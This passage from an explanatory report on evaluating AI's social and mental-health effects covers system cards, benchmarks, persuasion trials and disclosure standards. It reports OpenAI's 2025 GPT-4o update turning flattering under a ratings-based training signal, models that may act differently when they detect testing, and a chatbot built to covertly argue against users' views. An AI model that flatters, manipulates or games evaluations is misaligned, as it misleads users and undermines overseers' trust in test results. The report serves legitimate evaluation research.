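The fall in Sol's self-harm score was statistically significant. It is also larger than it looks, because the score is based on individual messages, while a person in crisis experiences the whole conversation. One bad message can be enough to hurt them. If a conversation has ten replies and each fails independently, the chance of at least one unsafe reply rises from 29% to 65%. Failures probably cluster in the same conversations, so the real figures would be lower.

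OpenAI released the model anyway. It had also tested the model on real traffic, where it saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm, and it promised to investigate why the results differed. The simulated users may have been unrealistically persistent. But conversations about self-harm are rare, so an experiment on real traffic could easily miss an increase in bad responses. An outsider can't tell which explanation is better without knowing how many such conversations the experiment included.

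In the same card, OpenAI reported results for under-18s for the first time. On its hardest cases about eating disorders, Sol met the company's standards for teenagers 80.8% of the time, up from 63.5%, while its score for emotional reliance barely changed, at 92.1%. Two months later, the child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found failures in five key areas, and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). These results can both be accurate because OpenAI measured the model against its own rules and Common Sense Media judged the product by different ones.

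Results for text may not hold for speech. When OpenAI tested its voice models on synthetic spoken prompts, the older voice mode responded acceptably to 57% of the prompts about mental health, and its successor, GPT-Live-1, to 84%.

Most such tests have focused on emergencies, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The company built this benchmark with more than 80 licensed mental health experts to cover ordinary troubles too, such as a difficult relationship. OpenAI's 7 October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes the benchmark alongside the simulated-user tests. OpenAI has since published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the models it released in November, so the August figures don't describe its newest models.

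Anthropic's results have also both improved and worsened. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that the two models responded worse than earlier ones to some discussions of suicide and self-harm. It dealt with this largely by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, on its own chat site, claude.ai. That protects people who use the site, but a company that builds a companion app directly on the model writes its own instructions, so its users may not get the same protection.

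Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on user well-being, but in some conversations about reducing harm its replies were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. Claude Mythos 5.1 had mixed safety results compared with Mythos 5, and Anthropic again found that instructions on claude.ai helped. Anthropic's product page for the newest model in this line, *Claude Fable 5.2*, refers readers to a system card for safety results. The page compares the model with its rivals on coding, science and office work, but not on well-being.

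In an independent test, the research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in mental health crises and 77 versions of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind. The models were released from May 2024 to July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes struggled when the danger was less clear, such as when a user wanted to write a story or role-play involving suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how real users talk about mental health. Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access so that it could compare the models with the consumer apps. This made the test more realistic than most outsiders could manage, but it also meant the test depended on the companies' cooperation.

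### The flattering update of April 2025

A test of this kind might have caught one failure at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and within days users were sharing examples of the chatbot praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April because, it said, the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable" (quoted in Moen, 2026, *is it safe to talk to chatgpt about your mental health?*).

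OpenAI explained soon afterwards that its automated tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update early had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for flattery, so it trusted the good results over the testers' vague unease. It later thought that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed to the flattery, because people often reward answers that agree with them.

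OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when other results were good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to let some users try updates early and give feedback.

This kind of flattery shows up within a few messages, so simulated users with bad business plans could have exposed it in an afternoon, but only if someone had thought of the test beforehand. The expert testers noticed the problem without being told what to look for. That is a good reason to keep them and to let them delay a release even when they can't yet explain what bothers them. Early users were a poor safeguard because they liked the flattery, just as many participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial preferred the sycophantic chatbot.

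### Signs of overreliance in real conversations

Researchers can also look for problems in conversations that people have already had. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They excluded histories that consisted only of role-play, since despair expressed in role-play may not be the user's own.

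They define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. For example, someone might leave important decisions to the chatbot or struggle to end conversations. They recorded harm separately, so that a user's affection for a chatbot would not count as harm by definition. Five people labelled the conversations, and the researchers then checked whether language models could find the same signs.

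At least one of the 14 worrying behaviours studied appeared in 72 of the histories (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Signs of harm to the person or their relationships appeared in 12 histories (10.5%). Even if all 12 were among the 72, five out of six people with a worrying behaviour would have shown no signs of harm. A chatbot that interrupted everyone at the first such behaviour would therefore mostly bother people who showed no signs of harm. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding in stages, based on patterns that recur and combine.

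For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one language model and setup detected the behaviour satisfactorily. Examples of some behaviours came from very few users, so the detectors may do worse on new people. The method also misses harm that users never mention to the chatbot. Some of the histories were long, but half of those with usable dates covered a few hours or less, which is too short to show someone growing dependent.

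Even so, this research can improve simulated tests. If real users who become dependent tend to ask for reassurance about the same worry night after night, a tester can give a simulated user that habit instead of guessing what dependence looks like.

### Do the scores predict what happens to people?

The most obvious objection is that simulated users don't always behave like real people. A language model playing a lonely man will keep typing until it reaches its objective, whereas a real one might hide how bad he feels or close the app. The project's own experts rated 81.4% of a sample of ImpactBench conversations as somewhat or very realistic, but a conversation that seems realistic can still differ from what a particular lonely man would have written.

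Simulated users don't have to be typical to help a developer choose between two versions of a chatbot. The developer can compare how the versions behave under the same pressure, as long as the one that does better under pressure also does better in ordinary use. OpenAI's self-harm results suggest that it may not, since the tests with simulated users found a decline that the experiment on real traffic did not. OpenAI treats the two as measuring different things. Its offline tests are close to a worst case, often using long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models, while measurements of live use show how common a problem is. A developer needs both, but only the offline tests are available before anyone uses the model.

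Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. The usual concern is that they behave better, but Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also consider that a model might misbehave because it infers that the tester expects it to. They checked the conversations for leaked instructions but could not rule out either effect. It helps to make tests harder to recognise and to check whether the model gives real users similar replies in similar situations.

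Effects that build up over months, such as fading friendships, are harder to test because ImpactBench conversations last at most six turns. Developers could run longer simulations, in which the chatbot remembers earlier conversations and the persona returns every evening. These would show whether the chatbot becomes more possessive or stops suggesting that the user call a friend, but not whether a real person would become lonelier, because the tester or the model playing the user makes up any changes in the simulated user's social life.

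The remaining step is to infer a chatbot's effect on people from its behaviour. This step hardly matters for some behaviours. A chatbot should not encourage suicide, and no developer needs a trial to justify testing for that. But many of ImpactBench's metrics concern behaviour that is bad only if it leads to harm, such as using pet names or claiming to have feelings.

The human trials support some of these metrics better than others. ImpactBench lowers a chatbot's score for expressing love or claiming to have feelings about the user. Kirk and colleagues found attachment but no average loss of well-being within a month among users of their warm chatbots, so a low score on those metrics might predict the same pattern. Measuring flattery has better support, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social contact.

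To find out which scores predict outcomes, researchers would have to measure both on the same chatbots. It would be better to make several versions of one model that differ in a single behaviour, such as how often they prompt the user to keep talking, than to compare existing models. The researchers would score each version with simulated users, randomly assign people to versions, and measure their loneliness, time with friends and satisfaction over at least several months. Existing models differ in hundreds of ways at once, and with only ten of them, even a correlation of 0.6 between scores and outcomes could be due to chance.

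If the versions that scored worst also left people loneliest, and the pattern held in a second group of users and with a second model, developers could use the cheap test on simulated users before each release with some confidence. They would still need to repeat the human trial occasionally, because training a model to pass the test may remove the behaviour the judge scores without removing the cause of the loneliness.

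## Can effects on society as a whole be foreseen before release?

Suppose a developer has built a model that lets a translator finish twice as many pages a day. The developer can establish this speedup before release, but can't establish what will happen to translators. Half of them could do all the work if customers want the same number of pages as before, but everyone could keep their job if lower prices lead customers to order twice as many. The result also depends on how many agencies buy the model, whether a rival sells a similar one next month, and whether courts accept machine-translated contracts.

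Other effects on society have the same problem. A developer can measure how much energy an answer uses, but the environmental damage depends on how many answers people ask for and how the local grid generates electricity. Inequality depends partly on who adopts AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimated that over half the population used AI in some countries, while the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Even a model that worked equally well everywhere would mostly help people in countries where AI use is common.

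Assessors can often foresee what kind of effect a system might have and how it would happen, but they are much worse at foreseeing its size.

### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations into three layers and illustrates them with misinformation. At the capability layer, testers check whether a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, researchers check whether people believe those statements, which depends on who the users are and how the product labels its output. At the systemic layer, evaluators examine whether the public loses trust in shared sources of information, which depends partly on whether a society has fact-checking institutions.

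A good result at one layer does not guarantee a good result at the next. For example, a model that rarely makes false statements could still damage public knowledge if millions of people stopped reading other sources.

Weidinger and colleagues surveyed existing evaluations in October 2023 and found that most tested capabilities, while few covered human interaction or systemic effects. Researchers have since run several large trials on human users, but systemic effects remain the hardest to test. These include most of Solaiman and colleagues' society-level categories, such as labour and concentration of authority.

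### Writing stories about the future

One low-effort way to start is to have people write short stories about how a technology might affect them in a few years. Assessors then read the stories for harms they had missed. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of generative AI in the news, recommends such scenarios for finding new issues, which a checklist of known harms cannot do. It notes that the scenarios are meant to be plausible, not to predict events.

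Language models can now write these stories in bulk. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) used GPT-4 to write stories about the harms of generative AI in the media, then rewrite them as if a rule from the EU AI Act were in force. People rated both versions.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) extended this to whole packages of measures against political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against political manipulation alone, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. The researchers searched these combinations with a genetic algorithm, a program that scores some random combinations, mixes the best ones and repeats. For each combination tried, a language model rewrote the stories, and a model prompted to imitate human raters scored how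 severe and widespread the harm now seemed.

The algorithm selected 11 measures on average when it considered only harm reduction, and severity fell by 1.76 points on a five-point scale. When cost and public support had the same weight as harm reduction, it selected only one or two measures, and severity still fell by 1.28 points. Cost estimates were a useful check, since one package selected only to reduce harm included 12 measures, four of which experts considered legally or technically unworkable.

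But the scores describe stories, and a model asked to add a new law to a story may simply write that the law worked. The model's severity ratings correlated well with people's (0.79 on 18 test stories), but this shows only that its ratings reflect how bad a story sounds to readers. Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived harm and want policymakers to use the method to decide what to study further. An assessor could reasonably use the harms and remedies the method identifies, but should not treat the scores as forecasts.

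### Ethics review before funding

A project team can easily ignore a worrying scenario. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review makes this harder by attaching a condition to funding. Researchers seeking a grant from the university's AI institute must write about a page on the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from fields such as anthropology, computer science and medicine comments on what they write, and the institute releases the money only after the researchers complete the process. Ordinary university ethics boards do not fill this role, because under US rules they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying research.

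Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals. One team wanted to build AI tutors. Before the team had a product to test, the panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. It also worried that a tutor rewarded for keeping learners engaged would focus on those who were easiest to keep and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The team agreed to design for classrooms with a teacher present and to test the tutors with diverse groups.

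In a survey, 58% of responding researchers said the review had influenced their project's design. In interviews, however, only four of 16 could name a specific part they had changed, although others were too early in their projects to say. Some had also applied to this programme because they liked the idea of a review. This is fairly weak evidence that the review changes research, and it doesn't show whether the research does less harm as a result.

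The review's early timing probably helps. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, traced 446 papers that were flagged for ethics at a major AI conference and then rejected or withdrawn. In 83% of cases, the methods and procedures that had caused concern were unchanged in the next public version. By the time reviewers see a paper, the researchers have usually collected the data and run most of the experiments. One of the Stanford researchers gave the same reason for not acting on the panel's advice. The 58% and the 83% are not directly comparable, though, because Bernstein and colleagues asked researchers about their work while Nishi and colleagues compared manuscripts. The conference figures also leave out anyone who abandoned a project after a flag.

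The Stanford process is better at producing safeguards than forecasts. At first, many applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began requiring a plan to reduce it. This was sensible, but it gave applicants less reason to estimate how likely the harm was. The review had covered over 160 proposals by November 2024. According to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, bias came up in 80% of its projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. When most projects have the same risks, listing them does little to help a funder decide which project to worry about most.

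### Experiments on political persuasion

Researchers can measure one step in the chain that leads to an effect on society. For effects on public debate, one such step is a chatbot changing someone's mind.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. A model told only to be persuasive shifted their ratings by 8.3 points on average, and one told to use facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than a point. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. Methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

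A developer can't infer a model's persuasiveness from its size, so each version needs to be tested before release. Training a model with ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points in persuasiveness, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on behaviour, in experiments that measured whether people signed real petitions.

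These participants all had a persuasive conversation because a researcher arranged one. To estimate the effect on an election, an assessor also needs to know how many voters would have such a conversation in ordinary life.

### From one conversation to an election

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports most of the figures needed for a rough estimate. In one experiment, a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points about a month later. The researchers also advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (0.88%) wrote at least two messages.

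They also asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an effect found in a survey experiment would survive in the real world. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The question was about video adverts, so applying the answers to chatbots is a further assumption.

Suppose a campaign shows the chatbot advert to 130 million American adults, about half the total, and everyone who changes their mind also changes their vote. Then the estimate is

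130,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.05 × 0.14 ≈ 8,000 votes

The table gives a range for each assumption and shows how the estimate changes if only that assumption varies. The ranges in the first two rows are illustrative, and the other two come from Chen and colleagues.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who see the advert | 65 million | 130 million | 195 million | 4,000 to 12,000 |
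| Share who have a conversation | 0.4% | 0.88% | 1.8% | 3,600 to 16,000 |
| Effect of a conversation (percentage points) | 5 | 5 | 13 | 8,000 to 21,000 |
| Share of the effect that survives in the real world | 1% | 14% | 60% | 600 to 34,000 |

The campaign gains 130 votes with all the low values and about 270,000 with all the high ones. Most of this uncertainty comes from the last row, whose high value is 60 times its low value. No other assumption varies by more than a factor of five. Better data on who sees adverts would therefore hardly improve the estimate, but an experiment in ordinary life could improve it a lot.

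An assessor can treat energy in the same way, multiplying the energy per answer by the number of answers and the emissions per unit of electricity. The developer can measure the energy per answer in the laboratory, but before release it has to guess the number of answers, so I expect that number to have the widest range for a new product.

### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment much closer to ordinary life. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some people to a version that, whenever the topic fitted the conversation, quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Others kept the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then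 had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, opinions shifted by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. A forecast of the secretly biased chatbot's effect based on the open conversation would have been about ten times the actual effect.

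The researchers' own forecast was wrong too. They had chosen a topic that fits many everyday conversations, tested their instructions on participants' earlier chats, and expected nearly everyone to encounter the argument at least once. After five weeks, only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, and the share reached 60% by the end.

They also replayed people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The third of people ranked highest did have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third ranked lowest, but their views did not change more.

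This experiment doesn't settle the last row of the table, because someone who clicks on a political advert knows what the conversation will be about. It also covered only one topic, and the chatbot had instructions to be subtle. A company willing to train a model for persuasion might have more success. But Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would normally get.

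Expert judgement can't easily replace such experiments. Chen and colleagues' experts disagreed by a factor of 60 about how much of an effect would survive. The same paper criticises OpenAI for rating the persuasion risk of its o1 model mainly on how persuasive people thought its messages were, because such impressions rarely match actual changes of mind. That mismatch is also a reason to distrust the harm scores models give to stories.

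Environmental assessors have some advantages because a dam stays in one place and they can measure the river after it is built. But they can't measure the same river without the dam. Velez and colleagues could estimate what would have happened without hidden persuasion because they had a control group, which a developer lacks if it releases a model to everyone on the same day.

Many forecasts are also too vague to check. For example, almost any outcome would fit a warning of "some disruption to employment". Developers could publish a few specific forecasts with each major model, such as a 5% to 15% fall in advertised translation jobs within a year, and report a year later on how accurate they were. Even wrong forecasts would help developers see which assumptions to correct.

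### Learning from the previous release

A developer with an existing product can look up some of the numbers that outside researchers have to guess. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, or about 25 in a sample of 250,000, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. With such figures, a developer could have guessed that a chatbot would get few natural chances to discuss a particular policy.

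Anthropic's Economic Index applies this approach to work, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a way to understand economic effects early enough for researchers and policymakers to prepare. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, followed automation patterns, compared with about half of use on its chat site. By January 2026, Anthropic had counted over 3,000 work tasks, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations, and most of those involved coding. Programming is therefore a good place to start looking for early effects on jobs.

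The data also show inequality in use between countries. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports from the index that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45% three months earlier. This trend gave developers reason to doubt that use of their next models would spread more evenly.

Records of use show which tasks an AI system performs, but not how it affects people's jobs. A company that automates its replies to customers might dismiss half its support staff, or it might keep them and answer twice as many questions. The conversations would look much the same either way. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that it had lacked information about Claude's effects outside users' sessions, and it presented the first results of a survey launched in April. The survey should help, but it may miss people who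 lost their jobs because their employer uses Claude, if they don't use it themselves.

Records of how people used an earlier model are least informative about what is new in the next one. If the earlier model was too unreliable to prepare a company's accounts, the records will show few accountants using it for that work, even if many hand the work over to the new model next year.

### Releasing a system in stages

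Weidinger and colleagues list staged release as a method for assessing systemic effects. A developer gives a system to a limited group, measures what happens, and expands access only if the results stay within limits it set in advance. Developers can check a model's behaviour on real traffic, as OpenAI did in an experiment with GPT-5.6, but effects on a whole market are harder to check this way.

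Suppose a city has 1,000 translators who each translate 100 pages a week, and the developer gives its new tool to 50 of them. They double their output and their earnings, while the other 950 lose about 5% of their work. The pilot looks like a success. The developer then gives the tool to everyone, but customers still want only 100,000 pages a week, so there is enough work for only 500 of them. The pilot did not reveal these job losses because they happen only when most translators have the tool.

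A better pilot would release the tool to every translator in some regions and to none in others, then compare earnings and employment between regions. This design is also imperfect, because translators can work for customers in other regions, but it might detect the problem. The developer could commit to pausing the release if average earnings in the release regions stayed at least 10% below those in the other regions for two months. It would also need to name someone with the authority to pause, since the sales team will have an incentive to wait for more data.

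Pausing a release works only while its effects can still be reversed. If agencies have dismissed half their translators, switching off the translation tool won't restore the old market, which is an example of the Collingridge dilemma. A developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and if it withdraws an online model, a rival may fill the gap. Bengio and colleagues call policymakers' version of this problem an "evidence dilemma", because early action may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A staged release can provide some evidence before the decisions that are hardest to reverse if each stage lasts long enough for the effects to appear.

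### Whose job is it to assess society-wide effects?

There is a good case that no single developer should have to assess AI's effects on society, because it doesn't know its rivals' plans and can't control how schools, courts or employers respond. Reuel and colleagues left society-level effects out of their study of developers' reporting because those effects depend on deployment. Weidinger and colleagues give developers the main responsibility for testing capabilities, and application makers the main responsibility for assessing how people interact with the system. They consider governments and other third parties often best placed to assess systemic effects, because these groups have specialist knowledge and governments also have a duty to take a long view. Weidinger and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind, which benefits from this division of responsibility, but their argument could still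 be right.

If each developer argues that others would cause the same harm anyway, nobody assesses the harm they cause together. In one Stanford case, researchers building models to analyse satellite images argued that their project added little to the risk of mass surveillance because authoritarian states already had the resources to build their own models. The panel pointed out that this argument depended on an assumption about what such states would find attractive.

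Developers also hold data that nobody else has. Outside researchers can test whether a mechanism works without this data, but usually only the company that runs the product can see how often it occurs in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues, for example, built their own chatbot, but they had to rely on Anthropic to learn how often people discuss elections with Claude.

It would therefore be reasonable to hold developers responsible for the effects of their own design choices, such as how persuasive they make a model, and to expect them to share usage figures by task and country in a form that protects users. A public body could combine those figures across companies and compare them with official data on jobs, energy and public opinion. In the translation example, the developer knows how many pages agencies run through its model and the national statistics office knows what translators earn,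 but neither can tell from its own records whether the model is putting translators out of work.

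## What do developers assess and publish when no law compels them?

Anthropic publishes figures on how people use Claude largely by choice, and much of what developers report about the social effects of their models is also voluntary. Developers can usually decide how thorough to be and how much of the result to publish, whether they follow a standard or their own procedure.

### What binds a developer under a voluntary standard

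ISO offers ISO/IEC 42005 only as guidance, so an organisation can follow only part of it without breaking any rule. IEEE (2020) likewise classes IEEE 7010 as a recommended practice, meaning that organisations should follow it but don't have to. A company can also write its own procedure, as Microsoft did with its impact assessment template, and can change or drop it later. Even so, a supplier that tells customers it assesses every product, and then doesn't, may face a claim for misleading them.

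ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. It also requires organisations to assess how AI systems may affect people and society. *ISO 42001 Certification for Artificial Intelligence*, a page from SIS Certifications, which sells certification, lists fairness, transparency, explainability, accessibility and safety among the factors to consider.

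An organisation can get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 by setting up a management system and hiring a certification body, whose auditors check the system against the standard's requirements. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone itself (ISO, 2017).

Genesys' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page about the software company's own certificate, says fairly accurately that certification demonstrates use of the standard's management principles and controls. If the supplier of the CV-scoring software has a certificate, an employer can infer that the supplier has a procedure for assessing impacts, someone responsible for it, and records that an auditor has looked at. The employer can't infer that the software treats people with career breaks fairly, because the auditor checks the procedure and does not normally repeat the tests. A supplier that found a gap in shortlisting rates, recorded it and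 decided it was acceptable would probably keep its certificate.

*ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, from the accounting and consulting firm BDO, says that the standard's requirements help ensure that an AI system is fair. They may help, but certification checks how a company manages AI, which is weak evidence about any one product. The certificate does give the employer good reason to think that an impact assessment exists, and the employer should ask to see it.

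### How many organisations use the standards

It is hard to find out how many organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO surveys certificates every year, but the standard is not among the 16 listed in a certification firm's summary of the results, Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). A low count would not explain the omission, because the list includes a standard with only 26 certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 dates from 2023, so the survey may have come too early to include it. For comparison, organisations held 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, and about 1.5 million for ISO 9001, on quality management.

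Surveys of businesses give a rough idea of interest in voluntary standards. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 36% of respondents to a 2025 survey named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their responsible AI practices, and 33% named the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. These answers are weak evidence of adoption, since a manager who had only read a summary of a standard could truthfully name it as an influence. More respondents (60%) named the EU's data protection law, which is binding.

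The share of surveyed businesses with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in a year, but a business that has a policy may not carry it out. The average maturity score was 2.3 on a four-point scale, where 2 means that an organisation is still integrating its practices. The main obstacles were gaps in knowledge (59%), budgets (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%). The survey did not cover China.

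ISO/IEC 42005 is harder still to track. As with IEEE 7010, an organisation can use it without telling anyone.

### What developers publish about social impacts

Reports that developers publish are easier to count. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers had issued when releasing a model, along with 248 later sources, such as research papers and leaderboards. They collected these from July to October 2025 and compared first-party evaluations, which developers make of their own models, with third-party evaluations, which outsiders make. They used the seven model-level categories of Solaiman and colleagues and scored each on a scale from 0 to 3:

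- 0 means that the report contained no evaluation.
- 1 means a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias.
- 2 means a concrete result with little explanation, such as a score on a named benchmark.
- 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand the test and put the result in context.

First-party evaluations scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. The table shows how many release reports scored above zero in each category and how many third-party results the researchers found.

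| Category | Release reports scoring above 0 (%) | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33 | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | 35 | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 41 | 154 |
| Privacy | 17 | 162 |
| Financial cost | 46 | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8 | 0 |

The figures for environmental and financial costs reflect a lenient standard, under which a developer could score 1 just by naming the type of chip it used. Only 8.06% of release reports contained anything about labour, and third-party evaluators, who depend on developers' records for this information, did not supply what was missing. These evaluators concentrated on well-known American and Chinese models, so less popular models got little scrutiny from anyone.

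The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 overstates how much better third parties describe their tests. A release report scored zero for any subject it ignored, such as privacy, whereas a third-party paper on bias apparently did not score zero for the other six subjects. Two-thirds of the release reports' scores were zeros. Based on the study's tables, their average without those zeros would be about 1.7, still well below 2.64. Some of the remaining gap probably exists because Reuel and colleagues included only peer-reviewed third-party papers, and reviewers usually insist on a description of the method.

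Reporting has also declined. The average score for environmental cost fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The average for bias fell from 1.5 in the same quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. These averages fluctuate because some cover only four models, and newcomers that report little lower them. But individual developers have also cut back. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for the most recent one in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

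Developers publish some results only after release. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after the model came out, by which time many businesses had built products on it.

The scale measures how much a developer discloses, not how good its tests are. A developer that fully describes a badly designed bias test gets a 3, while one that spends six months interviewing its data labellers but keeps the findings private gets a 0, the same score as a developer that never considered its labellers. So the study can't show how much assessment companies do internally. It also has no category for well-being, so the tests of emotional reliance in recent system cards would probably have raised a developer's score very little.

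### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on a wider range of information, using 100 yes-or-no indicators, including the energy used in training and protection for whistleblowers. The average score was just over 40 points, down from 58 in 2024.

The two averages are not comparable, so they don't show that companies became much more secretive. Only nine of the indicators stayed the same between the two editions, while 55 were new and the rest had changed, often becoming stricter. The mix of companies also changed, and only seven submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. Individual cases are better evidence of a decline in disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

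In the 2025 results, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Only three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Ten disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact.

Companies also differed widely. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. IBM disclosed everything the index covers about the data, computing power and other resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral disclosed none of it. Wan and colleagues conclude that secrecy is largely a choice, since no outside pressure stopped IBM from disclosing. That seems right, although secrecy may hurt some companies more than others. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which tend to ask more questions than individual chatbot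 users do.

Even published results can be hard to compare. Stanford HAI looked at seven prominent models and found that nearly all their developers reported scores on the same popular capability tests. Across nine tests of safety and responsible AI, most scores were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. Developers also run their own tests, but a buyer can't easily compare one company's private bias test with another's.

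Reporting has improved most on how people use the models. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations by a non-profit that works with AI companies, found that the leading organisations had made significant progress in sharing this information. The public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers have warned about risks to entry-level jobs but have not published research on the abuse of workers or on how they source their own labour. This is consistent with the low figure for labour in the release reports.

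### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers including societal risks, to report publicly on safety, and to support research on bias and privacy. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

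The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

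Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company could have honoured another in private and scored nothing for it. The 53% is therefore not the share of promises that companies kept. The scoring was also too generous in places. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made neither got the points automatically. The eight that did make sound or images averaged 84%.

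Some of the promises were also too vague to check. For example, the companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying how. Meta got the point for its partnerships with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for such steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the promise. The two scorers initially agreed on about three-quarters of the scores.

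A bigger problem is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. Those that signed in July 2023 had an average score of 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies found it easy to sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that each company report six months after signing. Such reports could have described what the companies had changed, but the White House set up no system for monitoring the commitments.

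According to Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review had earlier asked the first seven signatories what they had done after a year, and six replied. From the companies' own answers, the magazine found more progress on testing and watermarking than on public reporting or rewards for outsiders who find flaws.

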